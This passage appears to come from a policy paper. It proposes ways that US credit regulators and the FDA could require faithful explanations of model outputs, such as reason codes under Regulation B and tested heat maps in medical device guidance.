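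For US credit, the strongest route is the official interpretation of Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could add a third example of how to choose reasons, written for models without a points table and using a reference near the approval line. Lenders would have an incentive to follow it, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects those who comply in good faith with an official interpretation. But the bureau has recently been withdrawing guidance, so it may be reluctant to do this. Banking supervisors could define "interpretability measures" in their model risk guidance and ask for a record of every variant tested. This would not be enforceable, but a bank's validators could cite it.

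The FDA can recognise technical standards, and a company can then support its application by declaring that its device conforms to one. The FDA would first need a standard that contains a faithfulness test. It could issue device guidance sooner. In the final version of its 2025 draft, it could ask developers to state what they claim a heat map shows and to report every test of that claim, as well as checking that users understand the map. In its guidance on decision-support software, it could state that a list of key variables counts towards independent review only if the developer has tested the list against the program. Guidance leaves companies free to use other methods, so the FDA would have to put any compulsory test in the binding rules for a type of device, like the existing rules for software that detects disease in radiology images.
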